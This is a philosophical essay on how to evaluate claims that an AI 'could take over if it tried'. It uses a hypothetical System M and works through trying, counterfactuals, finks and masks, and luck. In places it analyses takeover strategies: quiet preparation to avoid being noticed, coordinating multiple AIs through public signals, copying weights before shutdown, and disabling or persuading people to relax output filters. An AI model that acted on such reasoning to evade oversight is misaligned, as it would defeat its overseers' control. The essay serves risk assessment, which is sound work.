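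Discarding non-attempts can greatly change the result. Suppose a model receives 100 requests to break into a practice computer, refuses 60, tries the other 40 and succeeds in 36. It broke in on 36% of the requests but in 90% of its attempts, and only the second figure measures its ability. Discarding non-attempts should also remove answers in which a model deliberately underperforms, if the test can recognise them. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result becomes less reliable as more outputs are discarded.

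This explains what safety training usually does. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to adjust the model, leaves most harmful capabilities in place and mainly reduces how often the model tries to use them. As evidence, they note that a little further training undoes its effects and that suitable prompts get around it. They suggest that the amount of computing needed to bring out a capability by further training could measure how difficult it is to elicit, which would also be a rough measure of how unwilling an AI is to use it.

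They also recommend measuring a model's propensity to try separately from its ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that existing tests often confuse propensities with capabilities or refusals, and rely on "what would you do" questions instead of realistic situations. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a method that uses system prompts to push a model along a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, then estimates its propensity from its responses. The earlier work it builds on had scoring guides for only four propensities, one of which was a preference between red and blue, so this research is far from measuring how inclined an AI is to seize power.

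### When training has removed all trying

Harding and Sharadin recognise that perfect training is a problem for their account. If a model would never try to produce hate speech, even under adversarial prompts, they think we would want to say that training had removed the ability. But we might also think the model would produce hate speech if it tried. In a footnote they admit that they are "actually unsure if this conditional has a determinate truth value", because their notion of trying is so thin.

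The doubt is reasonable, and other parts of their account strengthen it. They identify a model by its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and they treat a retrained version as a different model. So there may be no circumstances in which *this* model tries to produce hate speech. We could instead imagine the version from before the safety training, a slightly altered version, or a new model with the same knowledge but different goals. These might not be equally good at the task, and we can't tell from the definition which one to consider. The test procedure doesn't help either, because evaluators would discard every output and have no attempts left to score.

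The question is easier for Lehrer's man, because we can picture the same man without the phobia, reaching for the candy. Something similar might be possible for an AI if researchers could find its goals inside the network and change them without changing its knowledge or skills. "If it tried" would then mean "if it had this goal and was otherwise the same". Harding and Sharadin allow that finding the best explanation of an output may require looking inside the model. Whether an AI's goals and skills are separate enough for such a change depends on how the system works, and could differ between systems.

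One repair they consider is the act conditional analysis, on which M can do X as long as some action available to M would result in X. They suggest measuring how available an action is to a language model by how likely the model is to perform it. Perfect training would then make any output that openly aimed at takeover unavailable, but the model could still send emails, write code and rent servers, and a takeover could consist largely of such steps.

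Most of Harding and Sharadin's paper is also about general ability, because the definition requires the model to succeed only in *some* set of background conditions. The takeover claim is about specific abilities, and for those they would consider only the conditions the model will meet in use. For example, if a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability to produce such outputs but lack the specific ability to produce them as deployed.

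### Plans that take months or years

Evaluators can tell fairly easily whether a model is trying to add two numbers, because one output is enough to judge by and they can rerun the query as often as they like. A takeover might involve thousands of outputs over a year, and many of them, such as those that earn money, would also fit an ordinary business plan.

Harding and Sharadin's test could still work in principle. Suppose an AI is befriending the company that controls its off switch. If control passed to another company and the AI promptly befriended that one instead, this would suggest that it was interested in the switch. If the first company merely changed its name and the AI carried on as before, that would be consistent with the same interest. But nobody can replay a year of real events with one fact altered. Harding and Sharadin also concede that behaviour never fully settles which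 explanation is best, and that a purely behavioural test can't separate two capabilities if they produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Their notion of trying works well for sorting the results of short tests but is much less useful for deciding when a long attempt began.

Estlund's condition that the person tries and doesn't give up is better suited to long projects, because it ignores attempts that the agent abandons. In a later reply to a critic, he applies it to people who would try and then give up, and maintains that this doesn't make them unable to succeed. But the condition assumes that the agent persists, even if it wouldn't. An AI that loses track of any plan after about a week might succeed in taking over if it tried and kept going for a year, but it wouldn't keep going that long. This could be seen as a weakness of will or of memory, and Berg (2022), in *Which Limitations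 Block Requirements?*, argues that there is no principled way to separate motivational limits from cognitive ones, and that both can be genuine inabilities. For estimating risk, it makes sense to assume that the AI starts trying, but not that it becomes more persistent than it is.

A bigger difficulty is deciding how much of the preparation counts as part of the attempt. The answer can make a large difference to System M's chance of success. In May, when it has to guess which route is open, that chance is 0.36. Suppose that in January it has no access to either route, and that its developer will give it access in May as part of its normal work. If trying means making an open bid for power, an attempt in January has no chance of success.

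Now suppose that trying can include quiet preparation. M could spend the four months from January to April finding out which route will be open, and then use it in May, when it would have a 0.72 chance of success. If it faces the same risk of being noticed and shut down each month, *r*, its overall chance is (1 − *r*)⁴ × 0.72:

| Chance of being noticed each month | Chance of taking over in May |
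|---|---|
| 2% | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.29 |

(If the monthly risk is above about 16%, M would do better to wait until May and guess.)

Suppose that "could" requires better than even odds. In the 5% row, someone who counts preparation as part of the attempt will say that M could take over if it started trying in January. Someone who counts only an open bid will say that M couldn't do it in January or in May. They agree about everything M might do and how likely it would be to work.

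If preparation counts as trying, it is hard to say how much preparation should count. M has a 0.36 chance of succeeding if it waits until May and then guesses, so perhaps it could already "try" in January by doing nothing. A much weaker system might succeed by behaving well for ten years while people gave it more and more responsibility. If that counts as trying, the takeover claim could be true of some unimpressive systems. Similarly, a six-year-old could become a surgeon if she tried, but that doesn't mean she can operate now.

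Stating when the attempt would start and finish removes the ambiguity. "Starting in January, M could take over by the end of May" and "M could take over within a day of making an open bid in May" are both clear claims. At the same odds, the first is much less alarming, because it can be true while the defenders still have four months to catch M.

A long attempt might also outlast the model that began it. In a footnote to *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith counts several AI instances as one agent if they share a causal history and are working towards the same outcome in the world. This includes copies of a model, updated versions that keep its goals, and new AIs it trains to share them. It excludes copies that each care only about themselves, since they would be rivals, like the clones of a selfish person rather than an altruist. By this count, a developer that replaced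 M in March wouldn't necessarily have ended M's attempt.

### Carlsmith's four types of advantage

AIs trained by different companies would normally count as separate agents, even if they happened to have similar goals. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes four situations in which AIs could have a decisive strategic advantage:

| Type | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over if it tried, without the cooperation of other AIs |
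| Coordination | A set of AIs would succeed if they coordinated, and they could coordinate if they tried |
| Short-term correlation | Humanity would be disempowered if a set of AIs all sought power within a fairly short period, even without coordinating |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a fairly long period |

Carlsmith thinks a coordination advantage is harder to prevent than a unilateral one, because people may have to use AIs to keep other AIs in check. If only a superintelligent security system can stop a superintelligent hacker, the two together might be able to defeat everyone else. But he points out that they might still be unable to coordinate, for example because they can't communicate without being monitored. He considers preventing coordination a neglected problem and a potentially important defence, at least against AIs that are only somewhat more capable than people.

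In the correlation cases, AIs act without a joint plan. Agent A escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself in one country, and later Agent B does the same in another, perhaps without having heard of A. If this happens often enough and people can't contain it, humanity could end up disempowered even if the AIs are fighting each other. People may have dealt with A before B gets going if the escapes are six months apart, but may not have if they are only a few days apart.

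A longer period therefore makes it more likely that every AI in the set will seek power at some point. But it also gives people more time to recover from each incident, so those attempts are less likely to disempower humanity. For a single AI, more time can only help, since it is still free to act early.

At the other extreme, perhaps humanity would lose if every AI sought power at exactly the same moment. Carlsmith notes that such timing is very unlikely without coordination. It becomes more likely if something gives many AIs a reason to act at once, such as a war or a natural disaster that leaves people vulnerable. One AI's open bid for power could also prompt others to act, because they might expect to share in its victory or fear that their own position would worsen if it failed.

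Carlsmith admits he is stretching the term "decisive strategic advantage" here, since AIs that don't coordinate needn't have a joint strategy. It is also doubtful whether the correlation cases involve an ability. A bridge might collapse if every driver in the city drove onto it at once, but we would normally treat that as a fact about the bridge, not as an ability the drivers have. Similarly, the correlation cases show how fragile human control is, which is worth knowing even if no AI or group of AIs has the ability to end that control.

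### Why a strong group may still be unable

Suppose ten AIs at ten different companies would overwhelm humanity's defences if they all attacked within the same hour, but not otherwise. Would they succeed if they all tried?

If trying means carrying out their parts of the attack in the same hour, then it is. But trying could also mean that each AI sets out to bring about a takeover, using what it knows. If the AIs can't communicate, and each picks one of the 168 hours in the coming week at random, the chance that all ten pick the same hour is 168 × (1/168)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁰. They are in much the same position as M with its two routes, because some combination of actions would work but none of them can tell which.

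Lehrer's problem also arises for groups. The person in his example would take the candy if he chose to, but he can't choose to. Similarly, the ten AIs would succeed if they coordinated, but they can't, because they have no way of making a decision together, even if all ten are eager to take over. This is why Carlsmith's definition of a coordination advantage needs its second condition, and why adding up the strength of the AIs in a group doesn't show what the group can do.

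Political philosophers face a similar question about whole societies. Southwood and Gilabert note that some of them have revived conditional accounts of political feasibility, on which, roughly, something is feasible when people would be likely enough to succeed if they tried. Estlund discusses a scheme devised by Joseph Carens, in which everyone works to earn as much as possible before tax and the state then makes all incomes equal. Most people would presumably work less hard. Estlund argues that this doesn't show that a society is unable to comply, because knowing that people won't do something is different from knowing that they can't. The number of unwilling people doesn't matter either, because if selfishness doesn't excuse one person, it doesn't excuse any of the others.

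By the same reasoning, if one perfectly trained AI is able but unwilling, so are a thousand copies of it. But Carens's scheme differs from the attack by the ten AIs because its rule is public, and each citizen can follow it without knowing what anyone else is doing at that moment. A society could therefore comply if its members were willing. The ten AIs have no such rule for when to attack, so they would fail however willing they were.

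But the AIs might be able to coordinate without communicating, if it was obvious to each that the others would treat some public event, such as the outbreak of a war, as the signal to attack. If each of the ten has an independent 0.9 chance of recognising the signal and attacking within the hour, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Blocking communication would then give much less protection than if the chance were 1 in 10²⁰. Copies of the same model might be especially good at coordinating this way, because they would tend to reason alike.

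Estlund also distinguishes between what justice requires and what anyone should actually propose. He thinks a theory can require a society to set up Carens's scheme and comply with it. But if people won't comply, setting it up may still be a mistake, and any practical proposal that ignores how people will behave is worthless. Developers who use AIs to guard other AIs are making a practical proposal of this kind. They need to know how likely the guards are to join an attack, as well as whether they could. (Carlsmith suggests asking the same question about groups of people who might already be able to take over a country.)

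That likelihood depends heavily on whether the AIs' choices are linked. Suppose a takeover needs five AIs, each with a 1 in 10 chance of deciding to join. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 1 in 100,000. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is 1 in 10.

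## Which facts are held fixed

Holding a fact fixed means keeping it as it actually is while considering what would happen if M tried to take over. To get M's 0.36 chance of taking over in May, we hold fixed the defenders' alertness, the fact that only one of the two routes is open, and M's ignorance of which one it is. Someone who imagined less alert defenders would get a higher figure without disagreeing about M.

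### "Can" as possible given certain facts

In the 1970s David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer each proposed that what "can" happen depends on some set of facts, and that the conversation determines which facts those are. Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, defined "can" so that something can happen if it is compatible with the relevant facts. One of Kratzer's examples, which Schwarz (2020) discusses in *Ability and possibility*, is "Hydrangeas can grow here". This is true if the local soil and climate are compatible with hydrangeas growing, even if nobody ever plants one.

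Lewis's example was speaking Finnish. An ape can't speak it, because of its larynx and nervous system. By that standard Lewis could, since his larynx and nervous system were capable of it. But he had never learned the language, so anyone looking for an interpreter in Helsinki would rightly have said that he couldn't. Holding that fact fixed as well makes "he can speak Finnish" false, although Lewis himself is the same in both cases.

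This is a version of the possibility view of ability, and Susie's bullseye still counts against it. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, adds that compatibility is too easy to satisfy. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it. It is also compatible with Donald Trump being President, and it would be absurd to conclude that Garrett can speak Finnish relative to that fact. These are objections to compatibility, and Garrett allows that "can" might still be relative to background facts in some other way. One such way is the conditional analysis, in which we hold the chosen facts fixed, suppose that the agent tries, and ask whether it succeeds.

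### Four kinds of fact

A takeover claim may hold fixed the model's weights, or parameters. It may also hold fixed the tools and access the model has, the readiness of the defenders, and luck, meaning how the chance events in an attempt would turn out. The table adds these one at a time for M and sets everything else in M's favour:

| Facts held fixed | Set in M's favour | Chance of success given an attempt |
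|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both routes open, defenders asleep | 0.9 |
| Weights, tools and access | Defenders asleep | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Weights, tools, access and defenders' readiness | Nothing | 0.36 |
| All of these, and luck | Nothing | 1 or 0 |

In the last row the attempt simply works or doesn't. (It is disputable whether there are any facts about M's luck if M never tries.)

The first row is close to one of Vihvelin's narrow abilities, which depend only on the agent. The second and third rows describe wide abilities and show that width is a matter of degree. The line between narrow and wide depends on where M ends and its surroundings begin. An AI agent is usually a model plus ordinary software that keeps its notes, runs its code and connects it to other programs. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, which puts the notes outside it. But one could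 reasonably treat the model and software together as the agent, in which case a better note-keeping program would improve M's narrow abilities without changing the weights.

An agent can also lose and regain a narrow ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vihvelin holds that an agent may lack a narrow ability at a given moment and still have the general ability, because it has the narrow ability at most other times. A pianist under anaesthetic is one example. An AI whose notes have become corrupted might be another, if we count the notes as part of it. Its failures during that time would be poor evidence of what it could do once the notes were restored.

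### How both sides can be right

Suppose that "could" requires a better than even chance of success. An engineer who looks after M says it couldn't take over in May, because she holds everything fixed as it is and gets 0.36. A security officer says it could. He is thinking of a thief who copies the weights and runs them somewhere with excellent access and no defenders, so he holds only the weights fixed and gets 0.9. They are both right, and they accept every number in the table.

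In a more ordinary example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane can ride her bike given her physical constitution, but not given that someone has stolen it. The conversation determines which of Jane's abilities the word "can" refers to, but not whether she has that ability. This answers a worry recorded in the entry, that this way of thinking makes Jane's abilities depend on what other people happen to be talking about. Likewise, M has a 0.9 chance in one set of circumstances and a 0.36 chance in another, whichever set the engineer and the officer are discussing.

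People who hold the same facts fixed can still misunderstand each other, because they may differ about what counts as doing the thing. In an example of Schwarz's, Charley can play the *Moonlight Sonata* but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. In one sense Charley can play Eddie's favourite piece, since he can play the sonata, but he couldn't do it on request if Eddie asked for "my favourite". "M can use the open route" is ambiguous in the same way.

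James Van Cleve objects that Lewis's view leaves some urgent questions unanswered. As Garrett reports the objection, a man facing a crocodile can escape relative to some facts and can't relative to others, "and that would be the end of the matter." This isn't a serious problem, because some sets of facts are better than others for deciding what to do. The man should hold fixed the crocodile, the river, the state of his legs, and anything else that will stay the same whatever he does.

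Decisions about M work the same way. Someone deciding whether to leave M running tonight should hold fixed the access it has tonight and the defenders on duty. Someone deciding whether to publish M's weights should hold fixed only the weights, because other people will then choose the tools, and there may be no defenders. The engineer and the officer are both right about M, but only one of their answers is relevant to a given decision.

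The main danger is changing the list of fixed facts partway through an argument. Suppose a developer tests M on an isolated computer, finds that it can't gain control of anything, and reports that M "can't cause a catastrophe". A manager reads the report and connects M to the company's network. The report was true with the isolation held fixed, but the manager has removed it. The mistake can also go the other way. If testers switch off the usual defences and find that M can take over a simulated company, it doesn't follow that people already depend on M's motives, because the real defences are still on.

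We should not hold fixed the fact that M won't take over, if it is a fact. It is incompatible with M taking over, so holding it fixed would make it false that any system that never takes over could have done so, however powerful the system. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning logical fatalism. In Garrett's example, a garden gate stood open all day on 1 May 1921, and a man with the means and opportunity to close it walked past. He could have closed it, and the gate staying open shows only that he didn't. Lewis agreed that we ordinarily leave out facts about the future when we say what someone can do.

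### How the attempt comes about

If M never tries to take over, any world in which it does try must differ from ours in some way before the attempt. How it differs matters, because whatever leads M to try might also affect its chances of succeeding.

Lewis (1979) worked out the standard answer in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, in reply to an objection from the philosopher Kit Fine. Suppose Richard Nixon had a button that would launch America's nuclear missiles, the launch system worked perfectly, and nobody could have stopped the attack. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But on Lewis's theory, what would have happened depends on the worlds most similar to ours in which he presses it. Fine pointed out that a world where a wire fails and nothing much happens is far more like ours than a world in ruins. The theory therefore seems to imply that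 there would have been no war.

The same objection applies to claims about AI takeover. The world after a failed takeover looks much more like ours than the world after a successful one. If overall resemblance decided what would have happened, almost every claim that an AI would have succeeded if it had tried would be false, even for the most powerful AI.

Lewis replied that resemblance in this everyday sense is the wrong measure. Assuming for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic, he compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button:

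| How the world goes | Drawback |
|---|---|
| It matches ours exactly until just before the press, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. War follows. | One tiny breach of our laws |
| It never breaks our laws. | The past differs all the way back |
| It starts like the first, but the signal vanishes in the wire. There is no war, though Nixon's fingerprint and his memory of pressing the button remain. | A second breach, for a match that is only approximate |
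| It starts like the first, but the signal vanishes along with every trace of the press. | An enormous and varied breach |

The first kind of world has to come out closest, because it contains what we think would have happened. Lewis got this result by ranking what matters for closeness:

1. Avoid big, widespread breaches of law.
2. Keep an exact match with our world over as much of space and time as possible.
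3. Avoid even small breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters people care about greatly, such as whether there is a war.

Lewis openly chose the ranking to fit conditionals that people already accept. This can look like cheating, but he thought that what we know about such conditionals should guide us to the right kind of similarity, not the other way round. That seems fair as an account of how people reason, but it limits the ranking's authority in a dispute about AI. The ranking can show how we would usually treat a case like M's, but not that we have to treat it that way.

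The usual treatment is to keep history as it is until shortly before the attempt, make a small change that gets M to try, and let events run from there. The defenders would then be exactly as alert as they actually are in May, and M's chance of success would be 0.36.

The change can't be completely sudden. Lewis points out that a match lying a foot from the striking surface can't be struck at that moment, because it would have to travel the foot instantly. He therefore allows a short transition period in which the world departs from ours just enough to bring the event about. M would need one too, since it has to form a plan before acting on it. If a monitor watches M's planning, the defenders have a chance to notice the plan during the transition period.

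The small change has to be one that lasts. Many AI models choose each word of their output partly at random, so a slightly different output wouldn't break any law of nature. But a stray word isn't a takeover attempt, and a model with no interest in power would probably drop the idea a sentence later. For a lasting change, an outsider might slip a malicious instruction into a document that M reads, or somebody might retrain M overnight. These changes would leave different facts in place. An outsider who wanted M to succeed, for example, might also tell it which route was open, and its chance of success would then be 0.72.

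A very late change can also be the wrong one to imagine. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) gives an example in which Fred truly tells Mary over the phone, "If I were there right now, I would give you a hug." The latest change that would get Fred to Mary is a freak gust of wind carrying him across the country, but he would then arrive too shaken to hug anybody. We naturally imagine instead that he set out earlier and travelled normally. An AI that had acquired a wish for power only a second ago might be similarly unprepared, and its failure would tell us little about an AI that had wanted power for some time.

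### When the change comes early

Lewis recognizes that people sometimes imagine an earlier change. In an example he borrows from P. B. Downing, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis calls this a backtracking argument, because it reasons from a change in the present to a change in the past. He thinks both conclusions can be right, in different conversations, but that we quickly return to the usual way of thinking, which holds the past fixed.

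Lewis uses the example of what Julius Caesar would have done if he had commanded in the Korean War. We can say that he would have used the atom bomb, if we give him modern knowledge, or that he would have used catapults, if we keep him as he was, but we can't say both at once.

For M, an early change would be a difference in its motives going back to its training. Suppose M tries to take over in May because training gave it a lasting desire for power. A model like that might have given some odd answers in tests, or probed systems it had no reason to touch, and people might have noticed. The defenders would then have been on alert by May. Say that alert defenders have only a 0.1 chance of failing to respond in time, compared with 0.8 for defenders who suspect nothing:

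| When M's motives change | M does its part | Defenders too slow | Right route | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the attempt | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| During training | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The early change makes success one eighth as likely, although M has the same skills and the same access in both rows. The lower figure holds only if the signs would certainly have put the defenders on alert. If the chance of that were one half, M's chance of success would be about 0.20, halfway between the two figures.

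Which row is right may seem to depend on what happens to the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws together fix everything that happens, so nothing could have gone differently without a different past or different laws. Lewis allows a small breach of the laws. Dorr argues that it is better to keep the laws and let the past vary, which seems to favour the early change.

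Dorr thinks the past would have differed only microscopically until shortly before the event. Small physical differences tend to grow quickly. Tiny differences in how a roulette wheel is spun change which number the ball lands on, and equally tiny differences can determine whether a neuron fires. So some lawful histories look exactly like ours until a moment ago and then diverge. On Dorr's view, as on Lewis's, the defenders would ordinarily have seen what they actually saw. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) proposes a third theory, meant to avoid both the breach of law and the different past. None of these theories gives any general reason to prefer 0.045.

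The exception is an event that has no late cause. Suppose everyone in the presidential line of succession was in Washington yesterday afternoon. If a big comet had hit the city then, the United States would probably still have had a President, although at first it seems otherwise. Dorr points out that all the big comets are a long way off, so this one would have had to be on a very different path for weeks or perhaps years. Astronomers would probably have seen it coming, and the government would have evacuated the city.

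Dorr thinks we could accept that conclusion but don't have to. We could instead hold fixed what happened on Earth, including what the astronomers saw, and suppose that very unlikely events hid the comet from them. The laws of nature allow this, since air molecules could happen to deflect the comet's light whenever anyone was looking.

An AI's goals may be more like the comet than the roulette ball. If M would have tried only if it had been trained differently, its motives would have to have been different for months, and we have to decide whether to hold the defenders' ignorance fixed anyway. Their ignorance would be less far-fetched here than in the comet case, because an AI that wanted power would have a reason to hide it and might succeed without any strange coincidences.

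Backtracking can raise M's chances as well as lower them. Dorr discusses an example from Frank Jackson in which someone stands at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement. If he had jumped, he would have been killed. But he isn't suicidal, so we could also say that if he had jumped, it would have been because someone had put up a safety net. Similarly, if M would never risk an attempt with a 0.36 chance of success, it would try only if something had improved its chances, such as learning which route was open. On this way of thinking, its chance of success if it tried would be at least 0.72.

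The right figure for estimating the risk depends on what the person making the estimate already knows. The chance of success given an attempt is a conditional probability, so it reflects anything an attempt would be evidence for, including earlier signs that people may have noticed. In January, before anyone knows what signs M will give, an estimate for May should allow for the possibility that the defenders will be on alert by then. In May, the defenders know whether they are on alert. If they have seen no signs and are no more alert than usual, the chance that they would be too slow is 0.8, even if M has wanted power since training. An attempt would then show that M's motives had changed recently or that M had hidden them well.

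The lack of warning signs is some evidence that M won't try to take over, but it doesn't make an attempt any more likely to fail. It would therefore be a mistake to argue in May, "If M were the kind of AI that would try to take over, we would have noticed by now and been ready for it, so an attempt would fail." Nobody has noticed anything, so nobody is ready.

### Finks and masks

In the cases so far, whether the defenders were ready was settled before the AI made its attempt. But some safeguards respond to the attempt itself. Philosophers have studied a similar problem about fragile glasses.

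The simplest account of fragility, which resembles the conditional analysis of ability, holds that a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two counterexamples. In the first, a crystal glass would turn into steel if anyone were about to strike it. The glass is fragile now, but it wouldn't break if struck, because by then it would be steel. Something that removes a disposition or an ability just as it is about to be exercised is called a fink. In the second, a crystal glass is stuffed with styrofoam packaging. It wouldn't break if struck either, but it is still fragile. The packaging is called a mask, because it blocks the disposition's effect without removing the disposition.

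A shutdown triggered by the attempt works like a fink. M keeps running and has its access until it starts to carry out a takeover plan, and then the shutdown stops M and removes its access. An output filter, which checks what M produces and blocks anything dangerous, works more like a mask. M can still write the harmful message, but the filter keeps it from reaching anyone.

The difference affects how much protection they give. Suppose M needs to get one harmful message out, and a detector catches each harmful message with probability 0.9. If the detector only blocks the messages it catches, M can keep trying. After 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one message gets out is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. If the detector shuts M down the first time it catches something, M effectively has one try, with a 0.1 chance of success. The real figures would depend on what else happens when the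 filter blocks a message. M might learn from each blocked message how to write one that gets through, or a person might read the filter's log and switch M off, which would make the filter part of a fink.

But a fink has to act quickly. Turning a glass to steel doesn't help if the glass has already cracked, and shutting M down doesn't help much if M has already copied itself to another computer.

In the reverse case, M has no access to a company's main servers, but an automatic system grants access to any program that requests it. M would therefore gain access just by trying. Someone who looked only at M's current permissions would conclude that it couldn't get into the servers, which is wrong in the sense that matters for safety.

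A different kind of safeguard would stop M from trying in the first place. One example would be a device that monitors M's internal workings and alters M's mind whenever M is about to decide on a takeover. This resembles a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt, in which someone stands ready to alter a person's brain if the person is about to make the wrong choice. The person happens to make the right choice, so nobody intervenes. Frankfurt thought the person could not have done otherwise, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people agree.

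A perfect device would keep M from ever trying to take over. When we ask what would happen if M tried, the closest world in which it does may therefore be one where the device has broken down. M's chance of success there is the same as if nobody had ever built the device. A good device would make a takeover much less likely by lowering the chance that M tries, but it would not make the takeover claim false unless it also stopped attempts already under way.

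### Abilities as dispositions

Finks and masks refute the simple conditional account of fragility, but nobody concludes that glasses aren't fragile. Some philosophers therefore suggest that the conditional analysis of ability fails for the same reason, and that abilities are dispositions. On Michael Fara's account, someone has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if and only if they are disposed to do it when, in those circumstances, they try to. Vihvelin and Michael Smith defend similar views, though both are more sympathetic to giving conditionals some role.

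This account handles Austin's putt well. A good golfer can be disposed to hole short putts when he tries, even if he misses one, just as a fragile glass may survive a knock. Similarly, M could be disposed to succeed at takeovers even if one attempt failed through bad luck. Fara thinks the account also handles Lehrer's red candy, but Randolph Clarke doubts it.

Clarke's main objection is about finks and masks. Suppose a fink or mask would stop me from doing something if I tried, and I have no control over whether it is there or whether it would stop me. I might still have a general capacity to do it, but Clarke says that "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity", and that in an ordinary sense I may well be unable to do it. A dispositional account seems to miss this sense of being unable.

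Fara and Vihvelin could reply that they are describing general ability, while Clarke is describing specific ability. That is a reasonable defence of their theory, but the takeover claim is about specific ability, so Clarke is still right about takeover.

Clarke's condition about control is useful here because many safeguards for AI are themselves software, some of which AI may have written. If M can edit an output filter's code, or persuade the person in charge of the filter to relax it, then whether the filter stops M is partly up to M. M could disable the filter and then attempt a takeover, and on the act conditional analysis that option counts. Testing whether the filter blocks dangerous messages is therefore only part of testing the safeguard. The tester also has to check whether M can disable or weaken the filter.

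People who hold the dispositional view have often assumed that a thing's dispositions depend only on what it is like inside. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argues that some also depend on its surroundings. A key that can open a particular door loses that power if someone changes the lock, although the key itself hasn't changed. Vulnerability is another of McKitrick's examples. A town can become less vulnerable to flooding because someone builds a barrier several miles away.

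If McKitrick is right, as seems likely, we can describe the output filter in two ways. It masks a disposition that M has because of its weights. But M together with its surroundings may simply lack the disposition to release harmful messages, in the way that the old key lacks the power to open the door with the new lock. The other safeguards also look different depending on whether we consider M's narrow abilities or its wide ones:

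| Safeguard | M's narrow abilities | M's wide abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Remain, but masked | Absent while the filter works |
| Shutdown triggered by an attempt | Remain in the stored weights | Removed by a fink |
| Erasing every copy of the weights when an attempt begins | Removed by a fink | Removed by a fink |
| Cancelling M's passwords when an attempt begins | Remain | Removed by a fink |
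| No network connection from the start | Remain | Absent |

A company may say that its product can't help anyone build a weapon, while a critic says that the underlying model can. Both can be right, because the product includes a filter that the model lacks. The critic's claim matters more if someone might steal the weights, because the thief would get the model without the filter.

Safeguards also differ in how easily they might have been missing. In notes found after his death, Lewis proposed another account of ability: someone is able to do something if there is no obstacle to it. Garrett explains that an obstacle is something that would prevent the action and that "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different." Garrett objects that this doesn't cover every inability, since nobody can sit and stand at the same time, even though nothing in particular is stopping them.

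The account works better for safeguards. A monitoring team on duty day and night would still be there if the attempt came an hour later, so it is an obstacle. An engineer who happens to be awake at three in the morning and glances at the right log might also stop M. But if she had gone to bed at her usual time, the attempt would have succeeded, so on Lewis's later account she was no obstacle, and M was able to take over even though it failed.

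## Luck, control and how likely success must be

M could fail through bad luck, such as an engineer happening to glance at the right log, but it could also succeed through good luck. Suppose M tries to take over with only a 2% chance of success, and succeeds. It would be strange to say afterwards that M couldn't have taken over. But the day before, the claim that M could take over if it tried would have seemed exaggerated.

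### Kenny's darts and cards

In 1976, the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that people can succeed at something without having the ability to do it. A hopeless darts player, for example, may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Kenny himself could never remember how to spell "seize", so he guessed and was right half the time, but he didn't think he could spell the word even when he guessed correctly. He was attacking the view that ability is a kind of possibility, which implies that people can do whatever they actually do, because the actual world is one of the possible ones. *Week 1*, a seminar handout by Mandelkern (2024), quotes the main passages.

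Kenny accepted that one success can be enough to show ability if the task is too hard for anyone to manage by luck. His example was pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. M's takeover is only partly a task of this kind. If M succeeded in May, that would be some evidence of its skill, since a blunder would have ended the attempt, but no evidence that it knew which route was open.

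Kenny's other well-known example is a pack of cards. Without looking, he can pick a card that is either red or black, because every card is one or the other. But he can't pick a red card on request, or a black one. On the standard possibility view, this combination is impossible, because if it is possible to pick a red or black card, then it is possible to pick a red one or possible to pick a black one. Similarly, M can pick a route that is either open or closed, but it can't make sure that it picks the open one.

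These examples set two attractive principles against each other:

- **Success:** if someone tries to do a thing and does it, they were able to do it.
- **Control:** someone is able to do a thing only if doing it is under their control.

If the hopeless player aims at the bullseye and hits it, Success implies that he was able to, and Control implies that he wasn't.

Part of the conflict disappears once we separate general from specific ability. Nobody thinks that one lucky bullseye shows a general ability to hit bullseyes. Mandelkern points out that Kenny's complaint about the darts player, who can't repeat his performance, seems to be about general ability, while the spelling example is about particular occasions. The takeover claim is also about a particular occasion, since a single takeover would be enough to worry about even if M couldn't repeat it.

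The dispute over specific ability remains. In favour of Success, it sounds contradictory to say that little Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but can't hit it. In favour of Control, most people won't agree beforehand that she can. (Boylan's *Abilities and Success* takes both reactions seriously, and treats the claim as a strong one before the event that we have to concede after a success.)

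### Three ways to require control

The strictest standard for ability requires a guarantee of success. Mark Brown wrote in 1988, in a passage quoted in Mandelkern's *Week 2* (2024), that someone who claims to be able to hit the bullseye means that "my success is (at least) reliable and (perhaps) reproducible". On Brown's analysis, a player can hit the board if and only if some action available to her guarantees that she hits it.

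*Agential Free Choice* (Fusco, 2020) develops this idea, drawing on a logic of action by John Horty and Nuel Belnap. Fusco imagines someone about to flip a fair coin who claims that if it will land heads, they can make it land heads, and likewise for tails. This claim is strange. It seems better for them to admit that they can't make the coin land heads, although it might.

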